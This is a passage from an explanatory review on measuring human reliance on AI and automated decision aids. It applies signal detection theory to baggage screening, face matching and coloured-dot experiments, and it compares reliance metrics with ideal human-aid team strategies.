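| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Name | 200 bags | Eardrum images |
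|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Beneficial reliance | 144 | 2,848 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Detrimental under-reliance | 0 | 284 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Beneficial self-reliance | 12 | 148 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental over-reliance | 4 | 174 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Beneficial over-reliance | 18 | 784 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Detrimental self-reliance | 18 | 746 |
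| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Beneficial under-reliance | 0 | 44 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Detrimental reliance | 4 | 411 |

Two of the measures are odds ratios, which Casolin and colleagues set out as follows. Let N be the number of all cases. For automation bias, G is the number of right answers that the operator gave up when the aid was wrong, and K is the number that the operator kept:

automation bias = [G / (N − G)] ÷ [K / (N − K)]

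For the 200 bags, this is (4/196) ÷ (12/188), or 0.32. A value above 1 means that the operator gave up more right answers than they kept. The other measure, detrimental algorithmic aversion, has the same form but compares how many wrong first answers the operator kept with how many they corrected when the aid was right. Both numbers are 18 here, so the measure is 1.

These ratios add little information to RAIR and RSR. When N is large compared with the other counts, automation bias is close to G/K, which is 4/12 in the example and can be calculated from the RSR of 75%. The dividing line at 1 corresponds to an RSR of about 50%, which has no special significance for accuracy. An operator who always followed the aid would have infinite automation bias, yet the team would be right on 90% of the bags instead of 87%.

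A third measure, technological impact, is the odds of an error without the aid divided by the odds of an error with it, across all cases. For the 200 bags, it is (20/80) ÷ (13/87), or 1.7.

Hedman and colleagues applied all three measures to the eardrum study. Technological impact was 1.4, so the advice helped overall. Automation bias was 1.2, and aversion was 0.94. Automation bias was higher among the least experienced physicians (1.2) than among those with at least 11 years of experience (0.9), which suggests that wrong advice misled novices more. However, the automation bias figures come from just three images.

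The eardrum data also show that people change their answers for reasons other than the advice. In 284 cases, or 9% of those where the participant and the AI were both right at first, the participant switched to a wrong answer. Some of the 174 right answers that participants gave up when the AI was wrong would presumably have changed anyway. The figure of 284 may be too high, since the eight counts imply an accuracy of 70% with the AI while the article reports 75%. A control group that answered twice without advice would show how many changes to expect from a second look alone.

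### The shift in the operator's criterion

Signal detection theory provides a measure of reliance that doesn't require operators to give an answer before they see the aid's verdict. An operator who uses the aid should have a lower criterion (c) after the verdict "knife" than after "clear", so researchers can calculate c separately for the two verdicts and take the difference.

Suppose the operator in the example follows correct verdicts at the same rate whether or not the bag contains a knife, and that the same is true of wrong verdicts. After the verdict "knife", the operator reports a knife on 81 of the 90 bags that contain one and on 4 of the 10 that don't. After "clear", the operator reports a knife on 6 of the 10 bags that contain one and on 9 of the 90 that don't.

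c after "knife" = −½ [z(0.90) + z(0.40)] = −0.51

c after "clear" = −½ [z(0.60) + z(0.10)] = +0.51

The shift is 1.03 standard deviations. It would be zero if the operator had ignored the aid, and infinite if the operator had followed every verdict, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. To judge whether 1.03 is too small or too large, researchers need a benchmark, such as the shift an ideal team would make with the same aid.

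Comparing the two criteria with a baseline from trials without the aid can also show whether the operator responds more strongly to one verdict than to the other. But the measure needs many cases, because it includes hit and false-alarm rates for the cases the aid gets wrong. One of the rates above is based on only ten bags in which the aid missed a knife. The formula for c also assumes bell curves of equal width, and Sterchi and colleagues found that this assumption does not hold in X-ray search.

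Hard cases that the operator and the aid both get wrong can create a shift even when the operator does not rely on the aid. In the version of the example where both are wrong on 12 bags, an operator who never sees the aid's verdicts still tends to report a knife when the aid does and to miss the knives that the aid misses. Sorting this operator's answers by the aid's verdict would give an apparent shift of 1.27, larger than that of the operator who used the aid. One remedy is to have operators judge the same bags without the aid, sort those answers by the aid's verdict too, and subtract the resulting shift from the one measured with the aid.

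### Does recording a first answer change the result?

RAIR, RSR, the switch fraction and the two odds ratios all depend on a first answer given before the advice, and Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on that answer. If the operator in the example switched on only 18 of the 36 bags because they were reluctant to change their first answer, RAIR would understate how much they rely on the aid at a checkpoint where the bag and the aid's advice appear together. Schoeffer and colleagues also point out that in many real decisions, people don't make a separate judgment before seeing the AI's advice.

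Researchers can instead infer reliance with a statistical model. Tejeda and colleagues, as described by Schoeffer and colleagues, built a cognitive model that estimates how a person uses advice shown together with the case. They checked its predictions in experiments where people classified everyday images.

Schoeffer and colleagues themselves propose a measure that requires only the AI's accuracy, the share of its advice that people accept, and their final accuracy. It places the final accuracy between the lowest and the highest values possible for that share:

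quality of reliance = (accuracy − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

The operator in the example accepts 85% of the verdicts of an aid that is right 90% of the time. Final accuracy could range from 75% to 95%, depending on which verdicts the operator accepts. It is 87%, so the quality of reliance is 0.6. An operator who never looked at the aid would still agree with 74% of its verdicts and be right on 80% of the bags, out of a possible range of 64% to 84%. This operator's quality of reliance would be higher, at 0.8, although the aid had no influence and the team was less accurate. Like the agreement fraction, the measure is flawed because it counts every match between the decision and the verdict as reliance.

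### Which measures researchers use

Raees and Papangelis searched two databases for studies published since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice through behaviour, and kept 22 studies from 729 results. Final accuracy was the most common measure (16 studies), followed by over-reliance (13), RAIR (10), RSR (9), under-reliance (8), the agreement fraction (8) and the switch fraction (8). Five studies reported accuracy on initial disagreements, and one used the weight of advice. In 20 of the 22 studies, participants gave a first answer before seeing the advice.

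The review concludes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance. Studies that use the same term may calculate it with different denominators. For example, the review's appendix defines over-reliance as the number of correct initial answers that people changed to wrong ones because of the AI, divided by the number of all initial disagreements with the AI. For the 200 bags, this measure gives a very different result from the error rate when the aid is wrong.

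| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases where the aid was wrong (or right) | 8/20 = 40% | 18/180 = 10% |
| Cases where only the operator (or only the aid) was right at first | 4/16 = 25% | 18/36 = 50% |
| All initial disagreements | 4/52 = 8% | 18/52 = 35% |

Over-reliance is the larger problem in the first row and under-reliance in the other two. Readers have to check the formulas before comparing two studies. Even the printed formulas can be wrong, since the same appendix gives the weight of advice with its numerator and denominator swapped.

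Another limitation is that the participants in 20 of the 22 studies were lay people or crowd workers, which about half of the studies reported as a weakness. Seven studies used a simulated AI. The tasks included classifying birds and leaves, spotting fake hotel reviews, planning trips and approving loans, and only a few involved medical decisions. It is therefore uncertain how well the results carry over to a radiologist or a trained screener, who knows the task far better and may have used the same aid for years.

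Raees and Papangelis also left out studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so they probably undercount those measures. Their search terms covered AI but not automation in general, which may be why their list includes no signal detection measures, even though human factors researchers have used signal detection theory to study decision aids for decades.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

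Researchers often add questionnaires to these counts. Trust ratings are easy to collect and don't require a participant's initial answer or a known correct answer, but they predict behaviour only weakly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI and how often they followed its recommendations, so self-reports explained about 18% of the variation in following the advice. Self-reports explained only about 7% of the variation in how often participants used the AI's explanations to decide.

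In the hotel review experiment, a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the main result. RAIR was 30% without highlighting and 39% with it, but average trust was nearly the same, at 4.45 and 4.40. Participants had reported their trust by rating statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" on a seven-point scale.

Trust and reliance can diverge for good reasons. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a customer who doesn't trust a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best option. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice because they think it is wrong.

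Trust ratings would not be enough to measure appropriate reliance even if they correlated perfectly with how often operators follow the aid's advice. A rating is one number for the whole aid, whereas appropriate reliance depends on which advice the operator follows. Two screeners could give the aid the same rating and accept the same share of its verdicts, while one accepted mostly correct verdicts and the other accepted many incorrect ones.

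## How well could the team do if the operator used the aid perfectly?

A team's accuracy of 87% is hard to judge without knowing what the same operator and aid could have achieved together. Bartlett and McCarley gathered seven models that predict a team's sensitivity from the sensitivities of its two members. Each model describes a strategy that a person could follow.

In this example, the operator has a d′ of 2 and the aid has a d′ of 3, the aid's sensitivity in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments. Both use a neutral criterion, so the operator alone is right on 84% of bags and the aid on 93%. Half of the bags contain a knife, a miss is as serious as a false alarm, and the operator and the aid err independently. Bartlett and McCarley designed their experiments so that errors were independent in this way. Participants imagined sorting mineral samples by colour while the aid tested the samples'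 chemistry, and the computer drew the aid's evidence from a bell curve that depended only on the right answer.

| Strategy | What the operator does | Team d′ | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement by tossing a coin | 2.42 | 887 |
| Probability matching | Accepts the aid's verdict in 93% of disagreements, at random | 2.90 | 927 |
| Best decides | Always follows the more sensitive of the two, here the aid | 3.00 | 933 |
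| No/no | Clears a bag only if both think it is clear | 3.09 | 887 |
| Contingent criterion | Needs less evidence after "knife" and more after "clear" | 3.27 | 949 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages their own evidence with the aid's | 3.54 | 961 |
| Optimal weighting | Does the same but gives the aid's evidence more weight | 3.61 | 964 |

### Strategies that ignore the operator's confidence

The operator and the aid disagree on 204 of the 1,000 bags. The aid is right on 148 of those and the operator on 56. An operator who ignores how clear or unclear each image looked can only decide how often to give way. If they accept the aid's verdict in a share q of the disagreements, picked at random, the team's hit rate H and false-alarm rate F are

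H = q × H₂ + (1 − q) × H₁

F = q × F₂ + (1 − q) × F₁

where H₁ and F₁ are the operator's own rates and H₂ and F₂ are the aid's.

With a coin flip, q is 0.5. H is then ½ (0.841 + 0.933) = 0.887 and F is 0.113, so d′ = z(0.887) − z(0.113) = 2.42. Bahrami and colleagues proposed this model for pairs of people who must agree on an answer.

In probability matching, q equals the aid's reliability. People often do this in guessing games, betting on the more likely outcome only about as often as it occurs. With q at 0.93, H is 0.927 and d′ is 2.90. The operator overrules the aid on 14 bags and is right on only 4 of them.

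Best decides sets q at 1 if the aid is more sensitive and at 0 if the operator is:

d′ = the larger of d′₁ and d′₂

This beats the other two because, as in the earlier example with 1,000 bags, overruling a more accurate aid at random lowers accuracy on average. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) uses a probability analysis to reach the same conclusion, that users who can't tell when the aid is likely to be wrong do worse by considering its advice than by routinely accepting or ignoring it. However, best decides requires the operator to know whether they or the aid is more accurate.

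The no/no strategy comes from Pollack and Madans (1964). The team clears a bag only if both members would, so it misses a knife only if both miss it:

H = 1 − (1 − H₁)(1 − H₂) = 0.989

F = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) = 0.215

These rates give a d′ of 3.09, which is higher than the aid's. Yet the team is right on only 887 bags, no more than if it settled disagreements by coin flip, because half of the bags on which the two disagree contain a knife. The d′ is higher because the errors are nearly all of one kind, with 5 missed knives and 107 harmless bags stopped. A single observer with a d′ of 3.09 could move to a neutral criterion and get 939 bags right, but a team that only has two yes-or-no answers to combine can't do that. The opposite strategy, yes/yes, stops a bag only if both members would. It has the same d′, but misses 107 knives and stops 5 harmless bags.

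A ranking by d′ therefore isn't always a ranking by accuracy.

### The contingent criterion

Always following the aid was the best policy in the earlier example with 1,000 bags because the operator's confidence carried no information. In signal detection theory, confidence is informative. A screener who sees the distinct outline of a blade has better reason to overrule the aid's verdict of "clear" than one who sees a vague shadow. Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model (1985) uses this information. The operator sees the aid's verdict first and then judges the image with a criterion that depends on the verdict.

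The ideal criterion follows from the probability of a knife given the advice. After the verdict "knife", that probability is 0.933, because half of the bags contain a knife and the aid is equally accurate on both kinds. The operator then looks at the image. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a knife are now

odds after looking = [p / (1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

where p is the probability given the advice, and the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier this impression is with a knife in the bag than without one. The operator should report a knife when the odds exceed 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds

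β = [1 − p(signal | advice)] / p(signal | advice)

When the aid signals "knife", β is 0.067 / 0.933 = 0.072, so the operator should overrule it only if the impression is at least 14 times more likely to come from a harmless bag than from one with a knife. When the aid signals "clear", the probability of a knife is 0.067 and β is 14, so the operator needs equally strong evidence of a knife to overrule it.

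The next step is to turn β into a position on the evidence scale. *Online Supplement 1* sets out the calculation for *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment in which participants consistently fell short of this strategy. For two bell curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance x from their crossing point is e raised to the power d′x, so

c = ln β / d′₁

This gives c = −1.32 after "knife" and c = +1.32 after "clear". With these criteria, the operator's answers would be as follows.

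| Aid's verdict | Operator reports a knife when there is one | Operator reports a knife when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| "Knife" | 99.0% | 62.5% |
| "Clear" | 37.5% | 1.0% |

The team's rates combine the bags on which the aid was right with those on which it was wrong:

H = H₂ × 0.990 + (1 − H₂) × 0.375 = 0.949

F = F₂ × 0.625 + (1 − F₂) × 0.010 = 0.051

The team's d′ is z(0.949) − z(0.051) = 3.27. (In the second line, 1 − F₂ is the share of harmless bags that the aid clears. The accepted manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's article prints one of the operator's rates there by mistake.)

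An operator who follows this strategy overrules the aid on 35 bags in 1,000 and is right on 25 of them. An operator who uses probability matching overrules the aid even less often, but does so at random, so most of those overrulings are mistakes. The 16 extra correct decisions, compared with always following the aid, come entirely from advice discrimination. To achieve them, the operator needs only a sense of how strong their own evidence is, not special knowledge of the aid's weaknesses.

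The calculation also gives the ideal criterion shift, the benchmark that was missing. In this example it is 2.64 standard deviations. For the operator who screened 200 bags with a 90% reliable aid, the ideal shift would have been 2.61, but the actual shift was 1.03.

Meyer and Kuchar (2020) point out in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* that the ideal difference in ln β between the two verdicts depends only on the aid, not on the operator's sensitivity or the costs of errors. But c is ln β divided by the operator's d′, so a less sensitive operator has to move the criterion further. With the same aid, an operator with a d′ of 1 should shift the criterion by 5.3 standard deviations, which in practice means almost never overruling the aid.

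When a miss is worse than a needless search, both ideal criteria fall. If a miss is k times as bad, the operator divides β by k. With k at 10, the ideal criteria are −2.47 after "knife" and +0.17 after "clear", so the operator accepts nearly every "knife" verdict and judges the other bags with a nearly neutral criterion. (Without an aid, the ideal criterion would be −1.15.) With the two ideal criteria, the total harm for 1,000 bags is equivalent to 157 needless searches. The no/no strategy brings the total to 160, so it works nearly as well in this situation and requires no calculation.

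### Combining evidence instead of verdicts

A yes-or-no verdict hides how close the aid came to giving the other one. In two of Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". An operator with that number can do better than the contingent criterion allows by adding up the two sets of evidence and applying one criterion to the total:

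total = a₁ × operator's evidence + a₂ × aid's evidence

Here a₁ and a₂ are weights, and both kinds of evidence are measured in standard deviations. The average total is a₁d′₁ + a₂d′₂ higher for bags with a knife than for harmless bags. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(a₁² + a₂²), and the team's d′ is the difference in averages divided by this standard deviation.

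With equal weights, this is the uniform weighting model:

d′ = (d′₁ + d′₂) / √2 = 5 / √2 = 3.54

The ratio is largest when each weight is proportional to the member's own sensitivity, here 2 for the operator and 3 for the aid. This is optimal weighting, which Sorkin and Dai described in 1994:

d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²) = √13 = 3.61

O'Brien and Feldman, in *Signal Detection Theory and Methods for Evaluating Human Performance in Decision Tasks*, explain the formula with geometry. Sensitivity is a distance, and two independent sources are like two directions at right angles, so the combined sensitivity is the hypotenuse of a right triangle. In their example, an operator reads four gauges, with a combined d′ of 1.30, and also gets advice from an automated expert. If the expert's d′ is 0.93, combining the two gives 1.60, whereas picking the better source gives 1.30. If the expert's d′ is 2.77, combining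 gives 3.06 and picking the better source gives 2.77. The gain from combining is about 0.3 in both cases, but it is proportionally much smaller with the more sensitive expert. O'Brien and Feldman found it difficult to tell from their data whether participants were combining the sources or picking the better one, partly because people's d′ often falls below what theory predicts, so a team that combines badly can look like one that picks the better source.

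Optimal weighting, according to Bartlett and McCarley, would require the operator to know how their own impressions vary for each kind of image, how the aid's evidence varies, and how much better or worse they are than the aid. They would then have to calculate a weighted average for every case. In this example, equal weights would lead to only 3 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 than optimal weights. But if the operator's d′ is less than about 41% of the aid's, an equally weighted average is worse than the aid alone.

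People can come close to the ideal in some group tasks. *Assessing and Improving Team Decision Making* (Sorkin, 2002) reports experiments in which teams of 5 to 15 people looked for a signal in noisy graphical displays. Their efficiency, defined as the squared ratio of the team's actual d′ to its ideal d′, was 0.8 or more in some conditions. In another experiment, people received estimates from 3 to 17 simulated teammates and weighted them almost ideally. Optimal weighting is therefore a plausible standard for a person, though an operator at a checkpoint has less time and usually gets only a verdict.

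### When the operator and the aid make the same mistakes

All the figures so far assume that the screener and the aid make independent errors. That is plausible if the aid has its own sensor, like the imaginary chemical test. But if both examine the same X-ray image, both will probably have trouble detecting a knife seen end-on, and the aid helps less if it tends to be wrong about the same bags as the screener.

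Sorkin gives the formula for an ideal team of any size whose members' evidence is correlated. For two members it becomes

d′ = √[(d′₁² + d′₂² − 2ρ d′₁d′₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between the operator's and the aid's evidence among bags of the same kind. The table also gives the result for an operator who doesn't know about the correlation and keeps the weights of 2 and 3, which are ideal only for independent errors.

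| Correlation (ρ) | Ideal d′ | Right out of 1,000, ideal weights | Right out of 1,000, weights for independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 964 | 964 |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 949 | 948 |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 937 | 932 |
| 0.67 | 3.00 | 933 | 922 |

A correlation of 0.5 removes most of the gain over the aid's 933 correct decisions. At two thirds, which is the operator's d′ divided by the aid's, the operator's evidence adds nothing. (At still higher correlations the ideal d′ rises again, but only for a team that subtracts part of the operator's evidence from the aid's to cancel the shared noise, which is hard to imagine at a checkpoint.)

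The last column shows that with a correlation of 0.5, an operator who combines the evidence sensibly but assumes it is independent does slightly worse than the aid alone. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) examines when a decision maker can be sure of gaining from an AI's signal without knowing exactly how it relates to their own. For yes-or-no decisions, the paper proves that a gain is certain to be available if the two sets of errors are negatively correlated, so that each party tends to be right where the other is wrong. Positive correlation doesn't rule out a gain, but it reduces how much of the AI's signal the decision maker can safely use.

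Elvers and Elrif (1997) tested the effect of shared information in *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*. Participants watched a system for abnormal states with the help of an automated alarm, while also doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm monitored the same, partly the same or entirely separate information. The more information they shared, the lower their combined sensitivity. The alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks, particularly when much of the information was shared, which Elvers and Elrif consider the more realistic case.

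People may also misjudge the value of agreement. In one of Sorkin's experiments, participants who received estimates from two groups of simulated advisers gave slightly too much weight to the group whose members tended to agree with each other, even when its estimates were no more informative than the other group's. Similarly, a screener might treat the aid's agreement as strong confirmation when the same umbrella frame has led both to the wrong answer.

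### The best setting for the aid alone

The aid's criterion also affects what the team can achieve. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed workplaces such as flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automated monitor raises an alarm and the operator then checks the data. Designers usually choose the criterion that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods show that this criterion does not give the best performance for the operator and monitor together.

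In the bag-screening example, suppose the screener looks only at bags that the aid marks, and judges each one as they would without the aid. The screener can then reject a false alarm but never sees a knife that the aid missed. The aid should therefore mark bags more liberally than it would if it worked alone.

| Aid's criterion | Aid alone, right out of 1,000 | Team, right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
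| 0 | 933 | 887 |
| −0.56 | 903 | 899 |

Making the aid less accurate improves this team's accuracy. For a screener who inspects every bag and stops any that the screener suspects or the aid marks, the aid should instead be conservative by the same amount. If the screener who sees only marked bags also used the ideal criterion for those bags, the aid's best setting would be closer to neutral, at about −0.2, and the team would be right on 943 bags. Designers therefore can't choose the best setting without knowing what the operator will do with the advice. Dzindolet and colleagues take this as a warning that a more reliable aid won't necessarily make a better team.

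Workload limits how liberal the aid can be. If only 50 of the 1,000 bags contain a knife, moving the aid's criterion from 0 to −0.56 raises the number of marked bags from 110 to 214, and nearly all the extra bags are harmless. Wickens and Colcombe write in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* that designers typically prefer a low threshold because they consider misses worse than false alarms, but that frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore the alarm. They cite Sorkin and Woods as showing that the team may outperform the operator alone only when the false-alarm rate is relatively low. In some systems that warn air traffic controllers of conflicts between aircraft, well over half of the alarms may be false.

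### When one member adds almost nothing

Even with independent errors and a perfect operator, some teams have little to gain. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the highest d′ that an operator can reach with an aid that gives only a verdict. Two members with a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. An operator with a d′ of 1 can reach only 1.08 with an aid at 0.5, and only 2.06 with an aid at 2. The gain is largest when the two are similarly good. Meyer and Kuchar also offer a shortcut formula,

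d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 d′₁d′₂)

which is optimal weighting with a deduction for what the verdict leaves out. It gives 3.35 for the operator at 2 and the aid at 3, slightly more than the exact 3.27.

The same pattern appears in correct decisions when operators of different ability work with the aid that is right on 933 of 1,000 bags.

| Operator alone | With the aid's verdict, ideal criterion | With the aid's evidence, ideal weights |
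|---|---|---|
| 691 (d′ = 1) | 933 | 943 |
| 841 (d′ = 2) | 949 | 964 |
| 933 (d′ = 3) | 974 | 983 |

If the aid gives only a verdict, the weakest operator can at best help the team get about one more decision in 3,400 right than the aid would alone, because the operator's own evidence is almost never strong enough to justify overruling the aid. This operator can help more if the aid also shows how strong its evidence is, since they can then see which verdicts were close.

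A weak aid adds little, even when the operator uses it perfectly. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. An operator who is right on 841 of 1,000 bags alone would be right on only 846 with perfect use of a 60% reliable aid. Meyer and Kuchar note that such an aid might still be worth having if it saved effort or helped the operator keep track of the situation. They also think their estimates of the possible gain are probably too high, because real operators and aids often share information.

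Such small gains are easy to lose. Meyer and Kuchar calculated that if the operator shifts the criterion too little, performance approaches that of the operator alone, and if the operator shifts it too much, performance approaches that of the aid alone. Which mistake does more harm depends on whether the operator or the aid is better. With the 60% reliable aid, ignoring every verdict loses 5 correct decisions in 1,000, while following every verdict loses 246. With the operator at 2 and the aid at 3, ignoring the aid is the worse mistake.

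| Operator's shift compared with the ideal | Right out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None (ignores the aid) | 841 |
| Half | 930 |
| Ideal | 949 |
| Double | 936 |
| Unlimited (always follows the aid) | 933 |

An operator does slightly better than the aid alone if they shift their criterion twice as far as they should, but slightly worse if they shift it only half as far as they should, even though they use every verdict and shift in the right direction each time.

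## How does under-reliance lower the team's performance?

An operator who under-relies on a good aid overrules it too often. Suppose the operator has a d′ of 2, the aid has a d′ of 3, and the operator chooses at random which disagreements to overrule. Out of every ten overrulings, about seven then replace a right answer with a wrong one, and about three correct a mistake.

An operator who considers how clear each image looks can choose better than that, but can still overrule the aid too often. With the ideal criteria, the operator overrules the aid on 35 bags in 1,000. If the operator shifts the criterion only half as far as they should, they need less evidence to disagree, so they overrule the aid on 88 bags. The extra 53 overrulings correct 17 of the aid's mistakes but replace 36 of its right answers with wrong ones, so the team gets 930 bags right instead of 949.

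The team still does much better than the operator alone (841). With this kind of under-reliance, the aid helps, but less than it could, so a comparison of aided with unaided performance would make the aid look like a success.

### Three experiments with coloured dots

In three experiments, Bartlett and McCarley compared people's results with the predictions of their seven models. Participants judged whether a 256-by-256-pixel image was mostly blue or mostly orange. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. After practising with and without the aid, participants judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid. They were told that the aid was 93% reliable and that they were free to disagree with it. On aided trials, the aid's verdict appeared for a second before the image. After every answer, participants saw whether they were correct.

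In the first and third experiments, the aid also displayed the strength of its evidence. In the third, participants also gained 5 points for each correct answer and lost 5 for each error. Bartlett and McCarley excluded five people who could barely do the task alone, leaving 36 in each experiment.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants recruited | 40 | 37 | 36 |
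| Gain in d′ from using the aid | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Shortfall from optimal weighting | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Shortfall from the ideal contingent criterion | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Shortfall from best decides | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Shortfall from probability matching | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Shortfall from a coin flip | −0.23 | −0.28 | −0.31 |

The aid helped in every experiment, but participants' d′ was still about 1 below the best possible. That standard is too strict for the second experiment, because the aid didn't display its evidence and participants couldn't weight it. The fairer benchmark there is the d′ that the ideal contingent criterion would give, and participants fell 0.65 short of it. In the other two experiments, participants could have used the aid's evidence but did no better than people who saw only verdicts.

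The teams did no better than the aid alone, and probably worse. Estimated from average hit and false-alarm rates, participants' accuracy was about 84% by themselves and 90% with the aid. They could have reached 93% by accepting every verdict the aid gave. The shortfall from best decides was too small to be certain in the third experiment, but across all three it was 0.29 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.41).

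These participants were about as good at their task as the operator in the bag-screening example, who could go from 84% alone to 95% by using the aid's verdicts perfectly. They therefore got a little over half of the improvement available to them.

### Too small a shift, or random deference?

Participants' sensitivity came closest to what probability matching predicts, but their criteria did not fit that strategy. Someone using it would accept 93% of the aid's verdicts in disagreements and so hardly ever overrule it, but these participants often did. When Bartlett and McCarley fitted the contingent criterion model to all the data, the average criterion was −0.54 after an "orange" verdict, which they treated as the signal, and +0.60 after a "blue" one. The ideal values were −1.19 and +1.19, so participants shifted their criteria in the right direction but only about half as far as they should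 have.

A different model fitted equally well. In that model, participants defer to the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are of their own answer. The best-fitting shares were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, meaning that participants had no common tendency. Bartlett and McCarley thought this unlikely and preferred to explain the results by a "sluggish criterion", meaning that people shift their criterion too little. People in other signal detection tasks do the same when targets become more common or errors are penalized more heavily.

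The interval that Bartlett and McCarley cite describes the average participant, which may hide large differences, so it doesn't support their conclusion that participants were unanimous in shifting too little. If every operator in the bag-screening example made half the ideal shift, their teams would be right on 930 bags in 1,000. If half of the operators ignored the aid and the others used it perfectly, the average shift would be the same, but the teams would be right on an average of 895 bags. The participants' 90%, or 900 bags in 1,000, is closer to the second figure, so a uniformly half-sized shift probably doesn't fully explain their result.

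Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, tested the two explanations against each other. In two experiments, participants read numerical values and decided whether they came from a signal or from noise. The task was easier for some groups than for others. A third model fitted the data best. In this model, people choose at random on each trial whether to set a criterion according to the aid's verdict or simply defer to it. If this model is right, people sometimes give the advice too little weight and sometimes don't weigh it against their own evidence at all. An operator who learned to shift the criterion further would still lose accuracy on the trials where they defer.

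### Screening bags and matching faces

Coloured dots are a convenient stimulus because every image is about equally difficult and the target can't be overlooked. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* tested a search for knives, also with an aid that was 93% reliable. Its three experiments varied when the aid's verdict appeared, how certain participants could be about the target, and how common knives were. Performance was similar in all three and closest to the coin flip, the least efficient of the models. In the bag-screening example, the coin flip gets 46 fewer bags right than the aid alone.

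People may do worse in a search task because not finding a knife feels like evidence that there is none, even when they have looked in the wrong place. Someone who can't find the knife the aid has reported might then overrule a correct verdict with some confidence. However, the exact ranking of models is less certain here than with dots, because X-ray search violates the formulas' assumption that the bell curves are equally wide.

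Face matching gives a clearer result, because researchers can compare people's accuracy directly with the system's. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, ran five experiments with online participants in Britain. Participants judged 84 pairs of photographs alone, then another 84 pairs either alone or with the verdicts of a simulated system. Carragher and Hancock based the simulated verdicts on those of a real face recognition system.

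In two of the experiments, the system was right on 97.6% of the pairs. It made only two mistakes in 84, so participants could gain very little by overruling it. Like participants in the other experiments with systems above 90% accuracy, they improved on their own earlier performance but did not reach the system's.

In the last experiment, one group had a better chance to contribute because all eight of the system's errors were on pairs that more than 89% of people judge correctly alone. Anyone who ignored the system on just those eight pairs would have got about seven right. But participants often failed to correct these errors, and they also overruled many correct verdicts. They relied on the system too much on some pairs and too little on others, so trusting it more or less on every pair would not have fixed the problem. *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching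 task* (Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) later reanalysed the five experiments with the models used for dots and bags. The teams again came closest to the least efficient models.

*Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024) isolates the effect of overruling a system, because the system it tested made no errors. It reports that participants became more accurate with the system's help but frequently overruled it, and that none of them got every pair right. Every mistake in the aided trials therefore came from rejecting a correct verdict. By the payoff definition, this might not always be under-reliance, since participants had no way of knowing that the system was perfect.

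### Better aids and harder tasks

If operators rely on every aid to a similar moderate degree, they fall furthest short of ideal performance when the aid is most reliable. Bartlett and McCarley tested this with their 60%, 85% and 96% reliable aids. Only the two better aids improved performance, but participants came close to the ideal with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the better ones, which is why the article's title refers to "ironic efficiency". In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) explains that people who neglect a poor aid are near the ideal only because the ideal strategy is to nearly ignore it.

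The same pattern appears in the bag-screening example if the operator, with a d′ of 2, works with each of these aids.

| Aid's reliability | Operator ignores the aid | Half the ideal shift | Ideal shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 841 | 845 | 846 |
| 85% | 841 | 893 | 907 |
| 96% | 841 | 948 | 966 |

The figures are correct decisions out of 1,000. Ignoring the aid loses very few correct decisions when the aid is 60% reliable, but 125 when it is 96% reliable. Making only half the ideal shift loses almost none with the poor aid, but with the best aid the team gets 948 right, fewer than the 960 the aid gets alone. Teams still do better with a better aid, but they fall further short of what they could have done.

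The difficulty of the operator's own task matters for a similar reason. The ideal criterion shift is larger for a less sensitive operator, so a moderate shift that suits a skilled operator is far too small for a weak one. Suppose two operators use the 93% reliable aid, and both shift their criterion by 1.3 standard deviations between the aid's "knife" and "clear" judgments. The operator with a d′ of 2 classifies 930 bags correctly, 19 fewer than with the ideal shift, while the operator with a d′ of 1 classifies 846 correctly, 87 fewer than with the ideal shift.

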